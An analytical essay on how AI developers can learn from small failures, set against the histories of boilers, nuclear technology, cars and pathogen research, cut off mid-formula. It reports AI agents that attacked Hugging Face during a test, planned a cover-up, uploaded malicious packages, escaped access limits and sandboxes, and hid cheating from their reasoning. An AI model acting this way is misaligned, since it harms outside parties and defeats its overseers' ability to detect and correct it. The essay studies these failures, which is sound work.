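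Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through warnings. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026) records that Hugging Face still didn't know whose model was responsible when it announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to the technical report it published in August.

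The attack also gave some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. They had warned in 2025 that defenders would be unable to use models trained to refuse security work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, reports that the safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face's defence, so the company used a Chinese model. The defenders also had time to act. According to WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference dispelled the idea that the attack had happened too fast to stop.

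Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. By mid-September, Anthropic had disclosed four such cases and Meta one, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. By then, outside researchers had discovered that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a shared code library. OpenAI confirmed the incident but called the agents' actions "benign".

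OpenAI had another containment failure on 20 September. An agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's summary of the company's report.

The public learned of some incidents within days but of others only after months. The dates for the RubyGems incident and a breach of an Australian government health portal come from the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

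| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems | May | September |
| OpenAI's models and the Australian health portal | June | September |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (the attack), later in July (whose agents) |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | By 25 September |

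Most of these failures happened before release, while companies were training or testing models. Iterative deployment usually means learning from what happens after release. The Franklin Institute confined its boiler explosions to a quarry, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests damaged organisations that had no part in them. Narayanan and Kapoor's robot also fails before anyone trusts it with important work, but they assume it does little harm at that stage.

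### The five conditions applied to AI

People learned from boiler and aircraft accidents when the failures were survivable and visible, investigators could find the cause, and someone had a fix in time and the authority to impose it. In 2026, AI met the condition of survivable failures better than it met the others.

Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and kept operating. But surviving these incidents doesn't show that people would survive a similar failure by a stronger system. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the July incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, puts the danger of AI wiping out humanity in the same class as an alien landing. Neither view rests on a measurement, and the incident doesn't show which of them is right.

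Some failures were easier to see than others. Hugging Face's monitoring worked, but the RubyGems incident took about four months to become public, and outsiders had to uncover it. Unlike a boiler, an AI agent can also act to hide a failure. The Nation reports that the agents in July used their message boards to plan a cover-up. Investigators could read those plans because they were in ordinary English, and Cotra worries that later swarms will hide their actions better.

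Companies can hide failures too. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish as much detail about the July attack as it did. European law requires companies to report some incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that the law's limits could leave similar incidents unreported.

Investigators found that the immediate cause of the July attack was a badly isolated test. It is harder to explain why the agents attacked another company to learn about a scoring program. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two rival accounts. In one, the agents formed a primitive society with its own institutions and culture. In the other, careless engineers gave ordinary software too much access. Rao adds that the record is too large for human investigators to read in full. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six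 days to work on it.

The explanation for a failure determines the fix, as the second Comet crash showed. If the main fault at OpenAI was poor isolation, better isolation should prevent a repeat. If training also produced agents that will break rules to get a higher score, isolation solves only part of the problem, and the company will depend on every future barrier holding.

An AI company can change the software on its own servers within hours, whereas a boiler-maker had to replace iron. But companies also build new models quickly, and a repair that works on one may not work on the next. The September failure came ten weeks after the July attack. By then, OpenAI may not have finished its repairs, or it may have repaired the wrong thing.

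Authority was weakest, because each company could change its own practices but no American regulator could order all of them to adopt the same fix. In their latest essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

### Robinson's objection and the answers to it

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, which is its policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He then resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

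According to Asianet Newsable, Robinson argues that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" because a company that strengthens its safeguards only when problems appear will keep having problems. He expects the failures to become more serious as models become more capable, and eventually one may be impossible to undo. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where no single person's mistake can cause a disaster.

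The method seems bound to produce some failures, since it relies on them for information. Whether those failures must grow in scale depends on whether safeguards improve as fast as capabilities. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it holds models back when necessary. The September failure supports Robinson's claim that failures recur, but not his claim about their scale, because sending queries to a chatbot is much less serious than attacking a company. However, two incidents are too few to show a trend in either direction.

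The industries that Robinson admires also learned by trial and error, through disasters that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes. AI companies can copy some of what they learned, such as redundancy, without repeating the disasters. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million times. But independence is difficult to achieve, because one manager might switch off all three to save time, or a capable agent might defeat all three by the same method.

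Kaplan reads the July attack differently, telling the podcaster Yascha Mounk that it was "a total failure of the test environment" and that OpenAI had been incompetent and negligent. He says the thousand agents were one program running many times at once, which is an ordinary way to save time. He thinks it was reasonable for OpenAI to have switched off its models' safety controls for the test, as engineers might cut a car's brake line to see what happens. In that comparison, OpenAI's mistake was to leave the test track open to a public road. His correction about the agents helps counter the idea of a recruited army, but copies of one program that can exchange messages may still do things together that a single copy couldn't.

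Bloomberg's editors take a similar view in *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial that The Korea Times ran on 12 October. They attribute the recent incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that known practices can mitigate, such as continuous monitoring and standard controls on *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which companies run tests. They expect AI models to cause more havoc and conclude, "Such is the price of progress," but they attach conditions, including confidential reporting of incidents to the government and clearer rules on liability.

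Kaplan and the editors make the technology look less frightening by putting more of the blame on the companies. If the necessary precautions were well known, some of the richest companies in the industry failed to take them. Robinson also blames the company's habits. He and Kaplan disagree mostly about what those habits would lead to with a much more capable model.

Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between them. They agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they don't think the problem of controlling AI agents is solved. As agents become more capable, companies will need new methods, usable tools based on existing research, and changes in how they are run so that staff use those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies choose to invest in it, a choice the companies have yet to make.

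### When safety measures might make things worse

Robinson wants stronger safeguards before the next failure, but the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that such safeguards might be a mistake. Their argument seems sound, but few people can accept its conclusion, so they present it as a puzzle and challenge readers to say which premise is false.

They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has the same form:

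1. A safety failure will certainly occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so none of the incidents of 2026 counts as one. They exempt most ordinary safety work, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

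A plausible mechanism behind the third premise is that safety work can make AI easier to sell, which brings in money for stronger systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not making this argument, observe that alignment reduced language models' harmful outputs and was instrumental in their commercial success.

The first premise carries the most weight. Suppose that the damage from a failure doubles every year, and that a safety measure either prevents the failure for good, with probability *q*, or delays it by *T* years. The measure reduces the expected damage only if

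(1 − q) × 2^T < 1

A three-year delay would make the damage eight times as great, so the measure would be worthwhile only if it had a better than 87.5 per cent chance of preventing the failure altogether. That is demanding, but far short of certainty. If *q* is zero, as Cappelen and colleagues assume, no delay is ever worthwhile.

They defend that assumption by arguing that safety measures always depend on fallible people and devices, which limits their reliability. They add that destruction, unlike safety, doesn't require precision, and that even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind. These are good reasons to doubt that the yearly risk will reach zero, but the total risk can stay low if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent this year and halves every year after that, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about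 2 per cent. If it stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century is about 63 per cent. So the argument is strong if safety stops improving but much weaker otherwise. Commercial aviation became far safer while still depending on fallible people, although aircraft were not becoming vastly more powerful every year.

The second premise also has a limit. If the first failure would kill everyone, delaying it can't make it worse and gives people extra years. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this for the climber but suspect that the harm from AI might have no maximum, since there are fates worse than death.

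The third premise is false for some safety measures. Chalk helps the climber go higher, but a limit on how capable a model may become, or a monitor that makes its developers stop, is more like a rope that stops her at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues make an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go higher but also let her catch herself as she fell. Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures resemble the handles, since a hospital with good backups suffers less from an attack, whoever or whatever carries it out. The puzzle therefore applies mainly to measures that let companies keep building stronger systems but don't reduce the damage a failure would do.

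Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that people will learn from the first failure, and answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This assumes that nothing changes between climbs, which someone who believes in learning would deny. Their better answer is that people and organisations have to absorb the lessons, and may do so more slowly than the technology changes. For example, the RubyGems incident wasn't disclosed for four months, and other companies couldn't learn from it during that time.

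### What small failures can teach

Lessons from a small failure could prevent one that kills 10,000 people if the two share causes. Learning from United's near miss could have saved the TWA passengers, because both crews made the same mistake. The July attack is useful in the same way because a catastrophe would probably share some of its causes. A more dangerous system could also exploit a badly isolated test or excessive access. Companies can fix both weaknesses without settling the argument over why the agents behaved as they did.

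To learn from small failures, a company also has to record them. Blocking an agent's attempt to escape prevents harm, but if nobody examines the attempt, the developers may build the next model the same way. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 attempted to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. If the same rate applied to 1,200 agents, they would make about 18 attempts. Anthropic can try to lower that rate and check whether it falls in later models. Bloomberg's editors cite independent evaluations in which newer models often do better than their predecessors on safety tests, which is some evidence that developers are learning.

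Small failures teach less about a lasting loss of control, because people could eventually stop the agents in every case that investigators have studied. Nobody can run a full-scale test of what happens when people can't stop them.

A fix can also hide a problem without solving it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. If companies respond to visible failures in this way, a fall in recorded incidents could mean that their models have improved or become harder to catch, and the companies would need other evidence to tell which.

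## When a comparison with another dangerous technology holds

Nobody can safely rehearse a loss of control over AI, so people on every side of the debate argue from technologies they understand better. Such an argument points to a feature that AI shares with the known technology. It also needs a reason why that feature produced the outcome in the known case, but people often leave the reason out.

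Boilers used to burst, and a pressure cooker might too, because both hold steam at high pressure, which pushes on the metal. Their metal walls don't support the comparison, since a biscuit tin also has metal walls and never explodes. A pressure cooker holds much less steam than a boiler, so it could scald the cook but not flatten a factory. The history of boilers is therefore a good reason to fit a valve to a pressure cooker, but it doesn't justify requiring cooks to have a licence.

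Three questions will test most comparisons:

1. Which feature do the two technologies share?
2. Did that feature cause the outcome in the known case?
3. Would any difference between them reverse the conclusion?

Whether a comparison holds depends on what the speaker wants to conclude from it. Amodei, for example, has written that the best analogy for AI "at the current stage" is to cars, airplanes or drugs. But Barron's, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Compares AI Risks to Nuclear Weapons, Proposes Safeguards*, quotes his warning that powerful models may soon look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials". The two comparisons are consistent because the first is about current models and the second is about more powerful ones that may arrive soon. The choice of comparison matters a great deal because governments let anyone buy a tested car but allow almost nobody to buy plutonium.

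### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for material in English, then followed up the reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance, examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. Someone who thinks the comparison is worthless is unlikely to write such a work, so the number of works doesn't show how many experts accept the comparison.

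Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address. Some deal with the early years, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had one. Others deal with rivalry between states, with international institutions and treaties, or with safety regulation inside one country. She noticed that older works tended to study the 1940s and newer ones tended to study later periods. She suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

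Her main finding is that many uses of the analogy don't require AI to be much like the bomb. The analogy can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. It can also supply warnings. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, and Toby Ord concludes that an AI project shouldn't put off its safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. Finally, the analogy can make ambitious proposals respectable, because serious people made them in 1946.

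Hatz is right about these uses, but they prove less than a close resemblance would. A concept or a warning gives researchers something to investigate, but they still have to find out whether AI is comparable in danger to a nuclear bomb. She lists the differences that most often mislead people: AI is software, private companies dominate its development, it changes quickly, inspectors would find it hard to monitor, and governments don't agree about its dangers the way they did after Hiroshima. There has also been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check which of its outcomes were luck.

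The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 comparisons for AI, including nuclear weapons. It groups them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge) or its side effects (a pollutant). The choice of comparison can decide who pays for harm. If American courts treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker may get some of the legal protection that websites have for other people's content. If they treat it as the author of what it writes, the maker may be liable.

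It is less clear how much a comparison changes people's minds. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those in public health. But most people in the virus group still preferred law enforcement. The effect may be different for AI, about which many people have less settled opinions. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collects metaphors that members of the public already use for AI, which can reveal what people think of it but doesn't show that a new metaphor would change their views.

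### Nuclear weapons

People who want international control of AI often cite nuclear weapons. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Others cite the same history when they call for a new Manhattan Project to put the United States ahead in AI.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that nobody could have counted on this, because the knowledge soon spread and even countries of modest means, such as Pakistan and North Korea, built a bomb. The scarcity of bomb material explains more of the low number than the bomb's destructive power, which gives governments a reason to want one as well as a reason to stop others from getting one. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large,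 expensive plants that inspectors can find.

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes a concentrated industry in which one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. So AI shares the feature that made nuclear controls possible, at least while training the best models takes enormous numbers of these chips. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers whom Hatz reviewed, thinks inspectors who focused on hardware could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones.

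Unlike plutonium, a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without depriving the owner of it. Chips also don't give off detectable radiation. The nuclear comparison therefore supports controls on who can train the strongest models, but gives little support to the hope of containing a model once outsiders have a copy.

Both sides also cite the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and plutonium and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve America's lead. Sceptics take the rejection as proof that international control of AI is naive. Supporters reply that the bomb had made powerful governments seriously consider an idea they would have dismissed in 1939.

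Sceptics are right that one cause of the Baruch Plan's failure could recur. The Soviet Union saw the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy as a way to preserve the American lead, and a plan to freeze AI development while American companies are ahead would look much the same to China. But the start of the Cold War also contributed to the failure, and the same two powers later agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, once each could destroy the other. The plan's failure therefore shows that rivals may reject a deal that favours the leader, but not that they would reject every deal.

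Setting up the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the Second World War, according to the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. A similar delay may be a bigger problem for AI. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recommends a quicker approach in which countries agree on norms of responsible behaviour and adversaries share safety technology, as the Americans and Soviets shared expertise that restricted access to nuclear weapons.

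### Nuclear power

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen draws the opposite lesson in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he calls the precautionary thinking that held back nuclear power a catastrophic mistake.

Nuclear engineers could be careful in a way that AI developers can't yet, because the engineers understood the physics. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction from AI, notes that the team cut some safety corners, such as building the reactor under a sports stand in a major city. But they counted neutrons as they stacked the layers of graphite and uranium, and Fermi worked out beforehand which layer would make the reaction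 sustain itself.

Engineers later learned to estimate accident risk by combining the failure rates of parts, such as a pump and its backup. In 1975 the American *Reactor Safety Study* used this method to put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. The study covered only two American designs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that such estimates can be several times too low even when the physics is well understood.

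An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, such as pumps. Its developers may replace it within months, and a new way of phrasing a request can produce behaviour that no test revealed. Robinson's comparison still supports copying the industry's habits, such as reporting near misses and keeping safeguards independent, but it would be a mistake to expect the same kind of numerical estimate of risk.

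Andreessen's comparison of AI with nuclear power depends on how bad the worst accident could be. Caution about reactors did harm, because countries burned coal instead and coal smoke kills people every year. Chernobyl was a terrible accident, but the rest of the world survived it and went on building reactors. If AI's worst accident would be similarly limited, his warning about caution applies to AI as well, but otherwise it may not.

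### Cars

Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks the ordinary duties of a manufacturer are enough. If a company isn't confident that its product is safe, he says, "then don't release it". He adds, "We don't need any new laws," in the same remarks, quoted in Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. In September 2026 he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that no carmaker would put an untested and unpredictable robotaxi on public roads, according to Vesti.bg's *Nvidia*, a Bulgarian report of the interview.

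Huang told Klein that society should shut down any laboratory that claimed it had no way to contain its experiments, because the damage to humanity would be too great. He also supports auditors, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). In October he went further and said that he would stop supplying chips to a customer building unsafe AI, though *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026) adds that his remedy is to accelerate, not slow down.

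Amodei uses the same comparison to argue for new laws. He wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to oversee technical testing of frontier models, like the testing airplanes go through. Both men think AI companies resemble manufacturers, but they disagree about what made manufacturers careful.

Car companies have sold and tested unsafe cars. Some General Motors employees knew about a faulty ignition switch for roughly a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity apparently did not prevent either failure. Carmakers also work under federal safety standards and a regulator that can order recalls, so their record is poor evidence that AI companies need no new laws.

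Huang's argument is stronger on liability, because existing law already gives companies a reason to hold back dangerous products. In *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, decadeseven explains how courts could apply the reasoning they use for cars to AI. They would ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether a reasonable design, warning or safeguard would have reduced it, and whether the company's failure contributed to the injury. A company could still be liable if its AI did something it never intended, just as a carmaker can be when an accelerator sticks.

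A car that hasn't left the factory doesn't injure strangers, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. Recalls could be easier for a model that runs only on its maker's servers, because the company can switch it off. But a company can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download. The comparison with cars works well for ordinary injuries and losses, but courts have no remedy for an irreversible catastrophe, because a lawsuit requires a surviving victim and a company that can pay.

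### Pathogen research

Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Amodei explained the idea in a 2025 talk, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Level two covered powerful systems with risks comparable to those of other technologies. Anthropic's models were then at that level, and he said they were starting to approach level three.

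Pathogens differ from boilers because the harm from an accident can keep spreading. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax very rarely spreads between people, so the deaths were limited to those who had breathed it in. In 2004 SARS infected researchers at an institute in Beijing and spread to people outside it. Health officials traced and quarantined hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak ended after nine cases and one death.

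If each infected person infects *R* others on average, and *R* is less than 1, then one escape leads to an expected total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

cases. That is two cases if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the outbreak can keep growing until people change their behaviour or the pathogen runs out of people to infect. A tiny accident can therefore be the start of an enormous one.

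Software can spread this way too. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself between computers and disrupted several thousand of them, a large share of the internet at the time. An AI agent that could break into computers and run copies of itself there would share the feature that makes a virus dangerous. The roon quotation from OpenAI describes this fear.

Some differences would make an escaped AI agent easier to contain, and others would make it harder. A large model needs powerful chips, so it can run on far fewer machines than a simple program could, and the owners of those machines can turn them off. But a capable agent might read about the plan to stop it, which a virus can't do. Comparing AI with SARS can't settle whether *R* for an escaped agent would be above or below 1, so researchers would have to test how well a model can copy itself inside a closed network,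 and repeat the test for each new model.

Supporters of caution cite pathogen research because laboratories seal the room before they start an experiment. Supporters of progress can reply that this research gives people vaccines, and that biosafety levels let most biologists work under light rules. Both readings are fair, but a biologist usually knows which pathogen they are handling before choosing a safety level, while an AI developer may not know which level a model needs until they have built it.

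### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was worried enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton.

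In an interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled checking the idea and finding it "just incredibly unlikely". Nautilus reports that he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Compton, however, later wrote that he and Oppenheimer had decided they needed further experiments. Emil Konopinski then did more careful calculations at Los Alamos, and Bethe said these had settled the matter before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion.

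The surviving detailed calculation is a secret 1946 report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, so its figures may differ from those Oppenheimer had at Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke explain the calculation in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). A nuclear fire can spread through air only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. The most important gain comes when two nitrogen nuclei fuse and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. The main loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so that energy escapes.

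The three physicists defined a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compared the rate at which heated air would lose energy with the rate at which fusion would produce it. The air could ignite only if the ratio of loss to production fell below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report used a value that exaggerated the danger. In one version, it assumed that the nuclei reacted whenever they collided.

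Even so, the safety factor fell only to about 1.6 as the air got hotter, according to the report's abstract, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes. At 1.6, the air would still lose energy 60 per cent faster than it gained it. The low came at more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Wiescher and Langanke say a bomb heats the air to only a few million. Another part of the abstract, in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that in a region large enough to burn, electrons would lose still more energy to light, which gives a further margin.

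The physicists nevertheless asked for more work, because their argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen fuses, and found that it does so less readily than the physicists had assumed. Alexander Zucker, who worked on the measurements, recalled that nobody had directly told him why they mattered.

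People often tell the story as if the safety factor were a probability, which is a mistake. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million, while other accounts give it as three in a million. Bethe said that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all. The 1946 report contains no such odds.

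A good theory can give a wrong answer if somebody leaves something out. In 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew the general lesson in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the possible flaw is the larger worry.

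AI developers can't yet do a calculation like the one in the 1946 report. They know every number inside a model but can't use them to work out what it will do in a new situation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei called models "very unpredictable" and said "we grow them more than we build them". Researchers have found fairly regular laws for how a model's average error falls as they train it with more data and chips, but these laws don't predict whether the model will deceive its users or break out of a test. Nobody has found an equivalent of the safety factor, a number that would rule out loss of control as long as it stayed above 1.

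The physicists' method of assuming the worst doesn't help much either. The size of a nitrogen nucleus limited how bad their worst case could be, and even that case was reassuring. A developer who assumes that a model is as capable and hostile as possible has to conclude that it will escape. Narrower limits are still available. For example, a government could estimate the maximum number of copies an agent could run on the chips it can reach.

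The Homeland Security News Wire opinion piece *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (September 2026) uses the calculation against people who warn of catastrophe. One of its targets is Amodei's suggestion that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. The piece correctly argues that the severity of an outcome isn't evidence of its probability. But in 1942 Teller had only a mechanism that nobody could yet rule out, not extraordinary evidence, and his colleagues still investigated it before they tested the bomb. Their example supports investigating Amodei's claim the same way, by working out how many computers such a swarm could reach and how quickly defenders could remove it.

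Huang calls estimates of a 10 or 20 per cent chance of human extinction unscientific. He has a point, since nobody has derived those numbers from a theory, but the same is true of estimates close to zero.

### Common misuses

Defenders of rapid development tend to choose technologies that turned out well, such as cars and electricity. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a harder case for them. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as refrigerator gases that seemed much safer than the poisonous or flammable ones they replaced. More than forty years passed before two chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Governments then agreed to phase them out, and the ozone layer is recovering, so the example also supports the view that societies can correct their mistakes.

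Critics tend to compare AI to technologies that caused disasters and leave out those that frightened people but then did little harm. In the 1970s, biologists feared that splicing genes between organisms might create new diseases. They paused some experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and resumed the work under safety rules. No epidemics followed. The rules may have worked, or the danger may have been small to begin with, and it's impossible to know which from the outcome alone.

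A fairer method is to choose cases by the shared feature before looking at how they ended. Someone studying whether a small laboratory escape can turn into a large one should count every known escape, including the many that infected only one person.

A difference between AI and earlier technologies doesn't by itself prove that AI is safe or dangerous, though people on both sides argue as if it did. Some say that AI can't do what a bomb does because it is only software. But while a company can switch a model off in minutes, a thief can copy it just as quickly. Others say that experience with earlier technologies can't reassure anyone because none of them could make plans. Yet the ability to plan could help an agent that defends a hospital's computers as well as one that attacks them. If AI turns out to be unlike plutonium, that removes one argument for locking it up, but its developers would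 still have to show that it is safe.

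## Weighing large benefits against a chance of irreversible loss

The history of other technologies can help identify which of AI's dangers to investigate, but it can't establish whether AI's benefits are worth a given chance of disaster. Economists have a standard way of weighing benefits against risks to life. The newsletter Platypus Economics illustrates it with airbags, which cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. American regulators value each life at around $10 million when they assess a safety rule, so by that standard airbags are well worth their cost.

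The $10 million value placed on a life reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, not what anybody would accept in exchange for certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The method suits airbags because each person's risk is small and crash records show how many lives airbags save. With an AI that might kill everyone, the risk to each person may be large and there are no comparable records.

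The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was criticising an editorial in *Nature* that had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. That limit is hard to defend, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and it isn't clear what would count as one flight of an AI. His general rule is easier to defend because it covers only which risks people can ignore. A risk too serious to ignore may still be worth taking, as when a surgeon operates despite a 1 per cent chance of killing the patient.

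### How small risks add up

If an activity has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the risk of irreversible loss is 1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk is about 10 per cent over a decade and 39 per cent over 50 years. This calculation assumes that the annual risk stays constant and that each year's risk is independent of the others.

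Some dangers come from a single step instead, such as switching on the first *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such a one-off risk against the risks humanity already runs every year, such as nuclear war. Suppose these yearly risks have a combined 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. Over 500 years they too would add up to a 39 per cent chance, so a single step with a 10 per cent risk would be safer if it removed all of them. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. But nobody has measured the 0.1 per cent, and a superintelligence might add new yearly dangers while removing the old ones.

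### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has written two papers on how economists should think about extinction from AI. He is now on leave and working at Anthropic, but Platypus Economics notes that he wrote both papers before he went there.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. To compare the two, he needs the value of a year of life, which he calls *v* and measures in multiples of a person's yearly consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

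chance of extinction × v < growth rate

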